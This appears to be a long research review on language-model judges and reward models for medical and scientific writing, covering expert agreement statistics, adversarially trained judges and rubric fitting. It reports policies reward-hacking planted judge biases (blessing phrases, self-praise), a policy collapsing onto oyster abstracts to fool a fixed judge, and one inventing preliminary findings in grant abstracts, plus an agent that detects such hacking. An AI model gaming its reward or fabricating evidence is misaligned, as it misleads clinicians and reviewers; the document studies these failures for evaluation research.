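| Feature with a bonus | Hacking began (step) | Detector's estimate (step) | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 91 | 86 | 44.4 |
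| Phrases of blessing | 68 | 75 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 454 | 36.1 |

Two of the hacked models still scored above the base model, so comparing them only with the base model would have shown an improvement and hidden the loss. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model with the blessings scored 10.7 and the model trained without a bonus scored 10.6.

Policies tended to pick up a feature sooner if it already accompanied good answers early in training. Self-praise, for example, was rarer in good answers than in poor ones, and in both tasks hacking began only after more than 450 steps. This pattern rests on six runs, but if it holds, the features that training amplifies first are also the hardest to separate from quality.

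The detector in the table is a language-model agent that reads the training log, including the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but can't see the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses which habit is spreading, measures it with small programs and narrows down when it took hold. Across the six runs, these estimates were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in one run where the habit spread gradually. A general coding agent using the same underlying model was off by 198 steps. Two simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 checkpoints without comparing checkpoints, each missed the habit in three of the six runs.

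People can also recognise such habits. Five of the researchers labelled the habit as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 answers, without knowing which stage of training each answer came from, and their agreement reached 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha. By the same measure, physicians hardly agreed on the language and clarity of discharge summaries. The two tasks differ in many ways, but agreeing that a feature is present is probably easier than agreeing on its value.

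These results come from favourable conditions. Each run had one planted bias, whereas a real judge has several. The ordinary judge used to measure true quality also has biases. All six runs in the detection test contained hacking, so the step errors do not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a policy that had only learned to write better.

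## What can blinded expert readers settle?

Clinicians can say whether a change in a note would alter how they treat the patient, which neither a second judging model nor a count of facts can establish. But clinicians are slow, disagree with one another, and may recognise which system wrote a text despite the blinding. How much a blinded reading can settle therefore depends on its design and size.

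### Comparing the base model with the trained policy

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a trained policy writes better discharge summaries than its base model. Each model writes one summary per patient, and clinicians compare the two. They need the hospital record to do this, because a summary with an invented normal blood pressure reads just as well as an accurate one. In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, a study of children's orthopaedic consultations, three specialists listened to the recording of each consultation before marking two summaries of it, one by a person and one by ChatGPT-4o.

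The readers shouldn't know which model wrote which summary, and software should shuffle the order within each pair. Removing the names may not be enough to blind them. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) uses data from four German clinicians who compared 35 pairs of discharge summaries. In each pair, a person wrote one summary and a language model instructed to match the human style wrote the other. Of the five criteria, the clinicians agreed most on "human-written", at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They were evidently mostly right, since they chose the model's text in only 13 of 175 decisions across all five criteria.

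Blinded readers may still recognise the newly trained model's text by its headings or length. An evaluator can ask them at the end to guess which text came from the new model, then check whether those who guessed wrong had the same preference as those who guessed right.

Length is harder to handle, because a word limit for both models removes a difference that real readers would notice, for better or worse. It is safer to compare the summaries at their natural length, then again with a word limit. Keeping only pairs that happen to be similar in length would select unusual patients.

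Each reader should list the wrong, invented and missing statements and grade their severity before saying which summary is better overall. A reader who has already picked a favourite may look less hard for its faults. Grading severity also keeps a missing penicillin allergy from counting the same as a misspelt ward name. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) let physicians answer "neutral" or "none" instead of choosing a text. Without "none", the less dangerous of two unacceptable summaries would be recorded as the winner.

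At least two specialists should read each text independently, because a single reader will miss things. This takes a lot of time. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of judging models in healthcare, describes a project called VeriFact in which three clinicians checked 13,290 statements about hospital stays against the patients' records. The work took 1,618 hours, or about seven minutes per statement. The clinicians agreed on 88.5% of single claims that a model had extracted from model-written text, but on only 66.6% of whole sentences from human-written text, so splitting a summary into claims may make its errors easier to agree on. The same design suits other specialised texts, such as grant abstracts, if the readers are reviewers from the field.

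### How many comparisons are enough?

If readers had no real preference, each summary would win about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference *p* at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

independent comparisons. For a 60–40 preference, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39 and the bottom is 0.1, which gives 194.

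| True preference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70–30 | 47 |
| 60–40 | 194 |
| 55–45 | about 780 |

These numbers include only pairs with a clear verdict. If a fifth of the pairs end in a tie, detecting a 60–40 preference takes about 243 pairs rather than 194. Genovese and colleagues report that physicians took ten minutes to rate each summary of a medical record. At that rate, one reader would need about 65 hours to read 194 pairs of summaries.

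Three readers who each judge the same 65 pairs produce 195 verdicts, but these aren't all independent. If their verdicts on a pair have a correlation of 0.3, the three readers count as about 1.9 independent votes, by the same formula that applies to panels of judging models. The study would then be equivalent to about 122 independent comparisons, and it would need 104 pairs to match 194. Adding readers makes the verdict on each pair more reliable, but it doesn't substitute for adding patients.

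In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built MIRA, an AI agent that works through simulated emergency cases. They had a language model judge whether diagnoses from MIRA and from human physicians were correct. A physician who didn't know the source of each diagnosis checked 200 of these judgments and agreed with 96.5%. For 37 patients with one diagnosis from MIRA and one from a human, the researchers tested whether the judge's mistakes favoured either source. They found no sign of this (*P* = 1.00), but such a small test can't rule out much.

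That test uses only the patients for whom the judge was wrong about one of the two diagnoses. If the judge erred at the same 3.5% rate on these 74 diagnoses, it would have made two or three mistakes. A significant result requires at least six such patients, with all the errors favouring the same side. With three, the lowest possible *P* value is 0.25, so the test would probably have failed to detect bias even if every mistake favoured MIRA. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of disagreements may limit the test's power. The result also concerns short diagnoses, which leave little room for style.

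Measuring rare dangerous errors takes even larger samples, so a study large enough to establish which model readers prefer can be far too small to establish which is safer. If readers find no severe error in 194 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Showing that training doubled the rate from 2% to 4% would take roughly 1,140 summaries from each model, if the two sets are independent.

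### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers who want to replace expert readers with a judging model usually report how well the two agree. The simplest figure is the percentage of identical verdicts, but two readers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention to the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

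In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), physicians and a judging model classified 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant. The four classes were good and bad answers to questions within the assistant's scope, and proper and improper handling of everything else. The physicians and the judge chose the same class 93.1% of the time. They would have agreed 53.1% of the time by chance, given how often they each used the four classes. Kappa is therefore 0.400 / 0.469, or 0.85.

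Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all texts belong in one class. Suppose two readers check 100 letters for dangerous errors. Both pass 90, and each flags five that the other passes. They agree on 90%, but because each passes 95%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is −0.05. Gwet's AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which is low when one class dominates. Here it is 9.5%, so AC1 is 0.89. Both values are correct, but only the raw counts show plainly that the readers agreed on 90 letters to pass but none to flag.

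Kappa is undefined when both evaluators put every response in the same class. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* tested chatbots on complications of wisdom-tooth surgery, and two evaluators put all 120 responses in the same class for recognising the problem. Chance agreement is then 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. The paper also warns that agreement between evaluators is not evidence that the scoring measures the right thing.

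Researchers often assess ratings on a scale with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts rather than from raters or chance. Some versions describe a single rater and others the average of several, which is always more reliable. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers rated 900 answers about mouth cancer, and the ICC of their average was 0.96 for accuracy and 0.74 for clarity. The standard conversion to a single reviewer gives 0.89 and 0.48, so about half the variation in one reviewer's clarity ratings did not come from differences between the answers.

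### Replacing the experts in German hospital texts

Pakull and colleagues asked how many decisions would change if a judge replaced the experts, a more practical question than how well the two agree. Clinicians had already rated summaries of medical reports and nursing records, compared the 35 pairs of discharge summaries, and marked errors in 710 sections of letters that explain cancer treatment to patients. Six open models then did the same tasks under several sets of instructions. For each kind of task, the researchers took a judge that had agreed well with the experts and counted the decisions that changed.

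| Task | Result of replacing the experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary on a scale | 57.2% of rating categories changed | 48.5 to 64.8 |
| Choose between two discharge summaries | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9 to 58.4 |
| Find errors in patient letters | 10% of major or critical errors missed | 5 to 18 |

A change of category can be a single point on a five-point scale, and a single clinician would also differ from the panel fairly often. The audit's benchmark for human raters was an average error of 0.53 points on report summaries and 0.82 on nursing summaries. Most judges matched that benchmark on nursing summaries, but all had larger errors on report summaries.

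The direction of the changes is more worrying than their number. On report summaries, the chosen judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rated succinctness 1.31 points too high on average and accuracy 0.66 too high, but thoroughness 0.48 too low. Used as a reward, this judge would encourage a policy to add material and give it little reason to remove padding or errors. Giving the judges the written rules used to train the human raters made their ratings less accurate for every model.

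These errors can occur even when measured agreement is high. For ratings, Pakull and colleagues used AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, so a one-point difference on a five-point scale counts as 94% agreement. Every judge had an AC2 above 0.9 for the organisation of nursing summaries, yet GPT-OSS-120B rated organisation half a point higher than the experts did on average and gave a different rating at least 48% of the time.

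In the paired comparisons, the percentages correspond to 73 changes in 175 decisions, and some of those changes were milder than reversals. The experts called 14 of the 175 a tie, and the judge never did. If those 14 are among the 73, the judge reversed the winner in the other 59, or 34% of all decisions. The experts preferred the human-written summary 84.6% of the time, and the judge preferred it 66.3% of the time.

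All six judges also favoured the model's text. When swapping the order of a pair changed a judge's choice, the new choice was more often the model-written summary. Self-preference cannot be the main reason, because judges that had not written the summaries switched to them more often than the model that had. Pakull and colleagues suspect that the judges share a preference for the surface features of model prose.

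The 10% miss rate is close to a best case. It comes from the Qwen configuration that found the most errors, which also raised many false alarms. The weakest configuration, which used a medical model from Google, found 13% of the errors. The reference set contained every major or critical error that at least one of two oncologists had flagged, so the figure excludes any error that both overlooked.

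### Why other studies look more favourable

Collaco and colleagues gave their judge an easier task, so their kappa of 0.85 does not necessarily contradict the German results. The judge followed a decision tree to place each exchange in one of four classes, with approved clinical guidance supplied as evidence. It did not have to rate how succinct or thorough an answer was.

On the most important decisions, the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. The physicians found 357 responses incorrect, and the judge accepted 35 of them (9.8%). This is similar to the 10% in the German letters, although Collaco and colleagues counted every incorrect response and Pakull and colleagues counted only major and critical errors. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treated the 1,285 exchanges as independent even though they came from only 112 patients. The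 assistant and the judge were both Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share misconceptions, though the physicians' verdicts would reveal any in these exchanges.

The other favourable result comes from a study of patient record summaries by Croxford and colleagues, as described by Genovese and colleagues. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854), and the median difference between its scores and theirs was zero. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

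Differences in criteria explain little here, because Croxford and colleagues used the PDSQI-9, a nine-item scale for clinical summaries, and Pakull and colleagues used adapted versions of it. The studies differ in language and models, but also in how they measured agreement. A judge can have a median difference of zero even if it rates some qualities too high and others too low. The German judges also did well on overall agreement, with AC2 values of up to 0.87, and their faults appeared only when the researchers examined each criterion separately. The ICC of 0.818 alone can't show whether o3-mini had similar faults.

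In another study that Genovese and colleagues review, agreement between models and experts did vary by criterion. Diekmann and colleagues compared five judging models with the median verdict of three experts on answers to patients' questions. The models matched the experts on 97.6% of answers for agreement with scientific consensus, 68.2% for missing content and 48.6% for empathy. The first figure is easy to reach because nearly all the answers agreed with the consensus. Still, a reward for completeness depends on noticing what a text omits, which is harder than recognising a false statement.

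### When the experts disagree

Even specialists find completeness hard to judge. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026), a senior ophthalmologist, a resident and a panel of language models rated the same 640 answers to questions about eye conditions. The table gives kappa for each pair of raters.

| Quality | Ophthalmologist and resident | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and resident |
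|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.664 | 0.788 | 0.745 |
| Empathy | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.736 |
| Completeness | 0.572 | 0.436 | 0.471 |

On completeness, the two humans disagreed about one answer in five, even though they only had to judge whether the answer addressed all, some or none of the medical questions. One reader's ratings would therefore be a poor way to detect a slight improvement in completeness from training.

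On accuracy, the judge agreed with each human more than the two humans agreed with each other. This doesn't make it the best of the three raters, because it compared every answer with a reference prepared by the senior ophthalmologist, so its verdicts partly repeated his opinions. The researchers also chose the 640 answers to include many that the judge had marked as wrong. This makes kappa more informative than in a sample with hardly any errors, but it also means the figures don't show how often the judge misses an error in ordinary use.

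In CLEVER, physicians compared GPT-4o with two smaller medical models from John Snow Labs, the company that ran the study. They preferred the smallest model for the accuracy of its clinical summaries in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%. Kocaman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as an evaluator, and its ratings differed considerably from the physicians'.

They suggest that GPT-4o recognised its own answers and favoured them. But they also write that GPT-4o preferred the smaller medical model, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. GPT-4o was instructed to rank the answers partly by conciseness, a quality the company had trained its own models for, so the cause of the divergence is less certain than the divergence itself.

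The physicians' judgments were also not a reliable standard. When they compared the smallest model with GPT-4o on factual accuracy, the ICC for a single physician was 0.14, with an interval that included zero, and averaging three physicians raised it only to 0.33. When they repeated the task two weeks later, they changed about 17% of their verdicts. Kocaman and colleagues hid the sources and shuffled the answers, but their paper describes the evaluators as employees in one place and as external contractors in another, which leaves a doubt about their independence that an independent panel would remove.

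### Are experts swayed by fluent style?

The physicians in CLEVER agreed most about conciseness and least about factual accuracy. Finding errors takes knowledge and effort, whereas anyone can see that a text is short. The quality that readers notice most reliably may therefore count for more than it should in their overall preference. This is a reason to have readers mark errors before they state a preference, but it doesn't prove that style misled anyone.

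Experts can overlook errors in text that looks acceptable. In another study that Genovese and colleagues describe, GPT-4o flagged answers about asthma that included drugs that do not treat it, an error the human reviewer had missed. In the rare-disease study by Zhao and colleagues, physicians' accuracy ratings rose slightly with answer length, though longer answers may simply have been better.

By contrast, the German clinicians overwhelmingly preferred the human-written discharge summaries, although the model's text imitated their style. The orthopaedic specialists who heard the consultations also rated human summaries above ChatGPT-4o's on critical clinical points. Fluency evidently didn't decide these comparisons. However, the German clinicians could tell which text a person had written, so prejudice against machines may have contributed to their preference.

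None of these studies gave experts the same content in plain and polished versions, which would measure the effect of polish. The two-by-two comparison of style and content works for human readers as well as for judging models. Each clinician should see only one version of a case, because someone who has read the plain version already knows where the errors are.

### Agreement before and after training

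None of these validation studies tested a judge on text from a model trained to maximize that judge's scores, so the judges' agreement with experts may not hold for such text.

In the exchanges that Collaco and colleagues studied, for example, the judge accepted 913 responses as correct, but physicians considered 35 of these (3.8%) wrong. Suppose training against this judge stops the assistant from writing answers that the judge rejects. The judge then accepts every answer, so its kappa with the physicians falls from 0.84 (for correct versus incorrect) to zero, although they still agree on 96% of answers. If training then made the 35 kinds of wrong answer ten times as common relative to the correct ones, 29% of the answers accepted by the same, unchanged judge would be wrong.

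Experts, like an outside judge, should therefore mark texts from several checkpoints to see whether the gap between their pass rate and the training judge's grows. If the budget covers only a small sample, it helps to include extra texts from those the training judge scored highest, where undeserved credit is most common, and then weight the results to match the proportions in the full set of texts.

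### Rating the rubric is not rating the answers

Experts can also contribute earlier in a training project. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three language models write criteria for each medical question and kept only those that all three supported. Two medical experts then compared these criteria with ones from a single model, without knowing which were which. Both rated the three-model criteria as more clinically relevant.

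This is useful evidence about the rubric, but weak evidence about what a policy will write to satisfy it. Requiring all three models to agree also removes any criterion that only one of them generated, however important.

A small Qwen model's score on HealthBench-Hard, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 6.3 to 39.0 after training on these criteria with a reward that also subtracted points for wrong statements. On five medical tests with answer keys, the changes ranged from a 4.6-point loss to a 3.5-point gain. Those tests don't measure how well a model explains something to a patient, so they can't show that the HealthBench-Hard gain is false. The experts in the blinded study could have helped determine whether it is, but they rated the criteria, not the answers.

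## What changes when the judge learns from expert texts?

Experts can influence a reward without rating anything, because a judge can learn from texts they have already written. Journals and funding agencies hold thousands of these texts. If the judge learns how they differ from the policy's, nobody has to list the qualities of good writing in a rubric and risk leaving some out. But the judge may learn only to recognise whether an expert or the policy wrote a text.

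Showing the judge a reference answer is enough to improve the policy trained on its ratings. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy on ratings of its medical answers made without a reference answer or rubric, it scored 23.9% on HealthBench. Giving the judge a reference answer for comparison raised the score to 31.7%. With rubrics, the policy scored 35.9% if they were based on reference answers and 32.0% if they were written without them. Training the policy to copy expert answers gave only 20.4%, so expert answers seem more useful as a standard for the judge than as text to imitate.

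### A judge that keeps learning

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues at Edison Scientific (2026) go further by training the judge alongside the policy. They call the method Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL).

At each step, the policy receives a request, such as the title of a grant proposal, reasons about it and writes a text. The judge, a separate language model, receives the request and the text but not the reasoning. It labels the text A if it classifies it as coming from a collection of reference texts and B if it classifies it as the policy's. The probability it gives to A is the policy's reward in GRPO training. Meanwhile, the judge learns to answer B for the policy's latest texts and A for the reference texts for the same requests. When the judge tells the two apart too easily, the software skips some of its updates so that its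 scores remain useful for training the policy.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes an earlier method with a similar aim, in which a critic compares the policy's answer with an expert's. That method uses one model as both critic and policy, whereas in RAL the judge can be much larger than the policy.

A judge that learns from expert texts could rely on superficial cues, such as length or layout, and the policy could learn to copy them. Bou and colleagues expect this to happen at first. They argue that once the policy has matched a cue, it no longer helps the judge distinguish the policy's text from expert text, so the judge has to rely on deeper differences.

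A small example shows why this could work. If the judge sees equal numbers of reference and policy texts and learns perfectly, the reward for a kind of text is

frequency in the references ÷ (frequency in the references + frequency in the policy's texts).

Suppose 60% of the policy's abstracts contain bullet points, but only 10% of the experts' do. An abstract with bullet points earns 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or 14%, and one without earns 0.90 ÷ 1.30, or 69%. The policy therefore learns to use them less often. Once it uses them in 10% of its abstracts, both kinds earn 50% and the layout no longer affects the reward. A fixed judge that scores bullet points higher would reward them throughout training.

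The argument applies to any difference the judge can detect, whether or not it relates to quality. If experts often write "we hypothesize that", the phrase earns a reward until the policy uses it as often as they do. The judge doesn't penalize a false statement that looks like a true one. The reward also no longer measures progress, since a reward of 50% may mean either that the policy matches the experts or that the judge is weak.

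### Tasks with a hidden answer key

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on tasks with correct answers, and used those answers only to measure the results. The policies multiplied four-digit numbers, wrote code to solve number puzzles, and worked out a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure. The table gives results in percent with 95% intervals. The puzzle score includes some credit for well-formed wrong answers.

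| Training | Multiplication | Number puzzles | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the answer key | 93.8 ± 1.7 | 85.8 ± 2.4 | 67.9 ± 3.3 |
| RAL, judge as large as the policy | 86.1 ± 2.4 | 71.8 ± 3.1 | 77.3 ± 2.9 |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9 ± 1.6 | 87.8 ± 2.3 | 81.6 ± 2.7 |
| Copying the reference answers | 0.5 ± 0.8 | 44.9 ± 3.4 | 94.5 ± 1.6 |

With a larger judge, RAL matched the answer key in multiplication and number puzzles, although it needed more training steps. Judge size mattered most in the puzzles, where a judge with 32 billion parameters gave a result 16 points higher than one with 1.7 billion. In multiplication, larger judges' scores also tracked the size of the policy's errors more closely, which suggests that these judges had learned something about correctness from examples alone.

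In chemistry, RAL scored almost 14 points higher than the answer key. Bou and colleagues suggest that this comes from fewer ties, because the judge can rank some wrong answers above others, whereas an answer key gives them all zero. But copying the reference answers worked better than either reward on this task.

These tasks test whether a judge can learn correctness when there is little else to learn. Each multiplication has one right answer, and the answer is a number, without tone or layout. In a clinical note, however, a judge could separate expert texts from the policy's by their style without checking the content.

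### The oyster abstracts

The policy in the next experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had to write a plausible research abstract. All 5,000 reference abstracts were medical or biomedical, but the instructions named no field, so the model could learn it only from the reward.

Bou and colleagues compared RAL with training against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They showed Haiku a real abstract beside each generated one and told it that the real ones were medical and biomedical. The policy received a reward of 1 if Haiku mistook the generated abstract for the real one and 0 otherwise.

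The fixed judge's reward rose steadily. By the end, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic in environmental toxicology. Their wording varied, but both examples that Bou and colleagues print describe exposing oysters with an average shell length of 57.2 mm to polyethylene particles for 28 days. With RAL, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell at first but then returned to about its original level.

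Such a collapse should not last if the judge keeps learning. If 98% of the policy's abstracts were about oysters and only 0.1% of the reference abstracts were, a well-trained judge would give an oyster abstract a reward of about 0.1%, because the topic alone would be strong evidence that the policy wrote it.

The comparison does not prove that keeping the judge fixed caused the collapse, because the two runs differed in other ways. RAL used a Qwen judge that scored one abstract at a time and gave a graded reward, while the Haiku judge compared pairs and gave an all-or-nothing reward. Training against a frozen copy of the Qwen judge would have isolated the effect. Still, the Haiku run is a clear case of judge-mimicry in scientific writing, which a reader could spot by looking at a few abstracts together.

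### Grant abstracts that pass as real

The most demanding test used grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A 32-billion-parameter policy received only a proposal's title and wrote its abstract. The 235-billion-parameter judge learned from about 20,000 real abstracts. It also continued to train on the policy's older abstracts, so that the policy could not exploit the same weaknesses again.

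To test the result, Bou and colleagues showed evaluators a title with one real and one generated abstract and asked which was generated. The *fooling rate* is the share of comparisons in which the evaluator mistook the real abstract for the generated one. Guessing would give 50%. The evaluators were five outside judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and people with a biomedical PhD or working towards one. The ranges are 95% intervals.

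| Writer | Five outside judges | Biomedical readers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | at most 4% | 44% |
| Policy trained to copy real abstracts | 4% ± 4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% ± 3 | 37% ± 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% ± 3 | 27% ± 8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% ± 3 | 21% ± 7 |
| Policy after RAL | 35% ± 8 | 55% ± 9 |

The rise from at most 4% to 35% is far larger than the margin of error. The training judge was a Qwen model and none of the outside judges were, so a weakness specific to Qwen cannot explain the rise. But the outside judges still identified the generated abstract about two-thirds of the time.

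The human result is much less certain. An interval of ±9 points corresponds to roughly 120 comparisons. If the 44% for the untrained policy comes from a similar number of comparisons, the rise of 11 points has an interval of about −2 to +24, so it could be due to chance. The trained policy's lead of 18 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is clearer, with an interval of about 5 to 31.

The human readers' fooling rate also had little room to rise. It was already 44% before training, and abstracts indistinguishable from real ones would fool readers 50% of the time. The outside judges' rate started near zero, so it could rise much further. Bou and colleagues suggest that language models detect subtle differences that people miss, although they did not test this. If they are right, much of the training removed signs of machine authorship that human readers had never noticed, which would have little effect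 on how often those readers were fooled.

The fooling rate is a poor measure of quality. The untrained 32-billion-parameter policy fooled readers 44% of the time, compared with 27% for Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model. Readers may have recognised Opus by its polish or its habits, but they probably did not find its science worse than the untrained policy's.

### Preliminary findings without a study

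One abstract that fooled all five judges and most of the human readers had a title about treating acute kidney injury with a "bioinspired" nanomedicine containing several antioxidants. The policy wrote that preliminary studies had shown that its nanomedicine protected mice better than bardoxolone methyl, a drug in clinical development. Nothing in the title supports this. The real proposal was about tiny particles made of tellurium and caffeic acid, which the applicant had tested in mice with a different type of kidney injury.

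The reward probably encouraged the policy to invent preliminary findings. Real abstracts can cite such findings, but the policy had none to cite. If real applicants often mention them, an abstract without them is easier to identify as generated, so inventing them would raise the reward. The policy that listed normal vital signs nobody had measured learned a similar habit from a completeness rubric, whereas here the habit would have come from honest expert writing.

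The writing may also have really improved. Bou and colleagues looked at some of the outputs and found that the arguments in later abstracts were more coherent, with hypotheses that followed from the supposed findings and aims that tested those hypotheses. A scientist with real findings could use that kind of help. But under the fooling rate, the policy gets equal credit for a well-built argument and for the invented evidence supporting it.

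Bou and colleagues propose giving both the policy and the judge actual research results. The judge could then learn that real abstracts agree with the results they report, and an evaluator could also check facts against the same source. Neither was possible when the only input was a title.

### Rubrics fitted to expert writing

Researchers can also use expert texts to correct a rubric, which people can read to see what the judge rewards. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section at a time from computer-science papers and had models write the missing section at about the original length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges.

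Without a rubric, the judges preferred the model's section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. With a model-written rubric for each paper, they preferred it every time. Those rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section that covered the whole paper scored highest. The human authors had left most of that material for other sections. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics had the same weakness.

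Li, Jin and colleagues then tuned the rubrics to favor the human originals. They gave another model the instructions for writing rubrics, the scores for human and generated sections, and details of where the human sections did worst. The model rewrote the instructions to increase the human lead, repeating this several times using eight papers. On five other papers, the human sections went from trailing by 4.2 points to leading by 2.8 on a 0-to-10 scale. Most of the change came from lower scores for the generated sections, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while scores for the human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The researchers also used those five papers to pick the best version of the instructions, so the final lead is probably somewhat too high.

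The fitted rubrics reward a section for keeping to its own purpose. This is sensible for a conclusion, which need not list every dataset again. But the rubrics also penalise exact numerical results in an abstract and score a slightly generic passage above one with accurate details that belong elsewhere. A doctor reading the abstract of a drug trial needs to know how large the effect was, so these rubrics could make medical writing worse.

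As in RAL, the judge has to be capable enough. With fitted rubrics for fiction and Wikipedia articles, three stronger judges preferred the human text on average, but the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 still preferred the model's text.

### Better judgment, or recognition of human style?

The fitting procedure rewards any criterion that scores human text above model text, even if it only detects human writing habits. Li, Jin and colleagues told the rewriting model to avoid superficial signs, but that instruction alone doesn't show that the model avoided them.

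The human lead over GPT-5.6 was larger when the human paper was rated higher, at 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium-quality ones and 0.37 for low-quality ones. A rubric that rewarded only human style should have given all three about the same lead. However, the quality ratings came from Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model that also helped develop the rubrics, so the pattern may partly reflect how that model rates writing. And if the low-quality papers are no better written than GPT-5.6's sections, the rubric gave them 0.37 points just for being written by humans.

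Judges may also fail to apply a rubric as written. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that a classifier could partly predict judges' scores from the rubric alone. That cannot explain the human lead, because the human and generated sections get the same rubric. But they also found that reversing the criterion or the text often left the judges' verdict unchanged. One could test the fitted rubrics similarly, for instance by adding a misplaced list of results to a human abstract and checking whether its score falls.

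Li, Jin and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with GRPO on the fitted rubrics, refitted the rubrics to the trained model's remaining weaknesses, and trained again. They fitted a third set of rubrics only for testing. GPT-5.6, which was not the training judge, scored the results on a scale where the human originals are set at 10.

| Policy | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
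|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After one round, the policy scored higher than the human authors on the rubrics it had trained on. On a second set of rubrics, which targeted its new weaknesses, it scored 3.4 points lower than the untrained model. Training had removed some faults and introduced others, and the first rubrics could not reveal the new faults, even when an outside judge applied them. After two rounds, the gain was 3.2 points on the first set but only 1.2 on the third. Since the third set was designed to expose the trained policy's faults, the 1.2-point figure may understate the real gain.

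Six of the eight other models tested also beat the human authors on the second set of rubrics, including GPT-5.6, which scored 11.5. This set seems mainly to describe what was wrong with one policy, since rubrics that captured expert quality in general should not have put so many models ahead of experts. Li, Jin and colleagues therefore report each model's lowest score across the three sets, which is 9.6 for the trained policy and 8.1 for the untrained one.

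A parallel experiment with stories suggests that the rubrics reward more than resemblance to human prose. Training raised the rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2, but the average sentence grew from 13 to 27 words, while the original authors averaged 17. The model's stories also became less like the human ones across 12 features such as punctuation and paragraphing. When the researchers added a reward for matching these features, the average sentence shortened to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the score did not reflect a change in style that many readers would notice.

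The best evidence of a real gain is a small blinded comparison. The researchers read sections written for their own papers by the trained and untrained models, and preferred the trained model's in 16 of 18 cases (95% interval about 65% to 99%), so chance is an unlikely explanation. They criticised the untrained model for cramming in the whole paper and giving unnecessary numbers, which the rubrics also penalise. But they had developed the method and knew what it was supposed to fix, so they may have recognised its output, and independent readers would make the result more convincing.

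The fitted rubrics probably corrected a fault in how judges mark these sections, but also picked up patterns specific to the models they were fitted against. To measure each effect, researchers could have blinded experts compare human and generated sections, including some pairs where the generated section is better. In those pairs, a judge that measures writing quality should agree with the experts, while one that only detects human style would still choose the human text.

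### Reward models for scientific writing

Some researchers train smaller, specialised models to do the judging. In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on labelled examples of related-work sections and peer reviews. The model reads the criteria, writes out its reasoning and gives a mark. In a second training stage, it reconsiders its reasoning and receives the highest reward for correcting a wrong mark.

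On peer reviews, the two versions of the model were right 71% and 69% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. On related-work sections, all three scored 83%. The two versions had no advantage in judging revised paragraphs, a task they were not trained on. They scored 78%, and GPT-5.2 scored 80%.

On another new task, the models had to decide whether two assessments of a paper agreed about its novelty. The two-stage version and GPT-5.2 were each right 74% of the time. But the assessments agreed in 56 of the 76 pairs, so always answering "yes" would also have been right 74% of the time. Şahinuç and colleagues leave it to future work to use these models as rewards for a writing policy.

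Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, trained writing policies with a specialised reward model. They started with writing requests that each had several requirements about content, style, format or length. DeepSeek-R1 answered each request with all its requirements and again with some removed, and the reward model learned to prefer the answer to the full request. Because the same model wrote both answers, the reward model could not identify the preferred one by telling human from machine writing.

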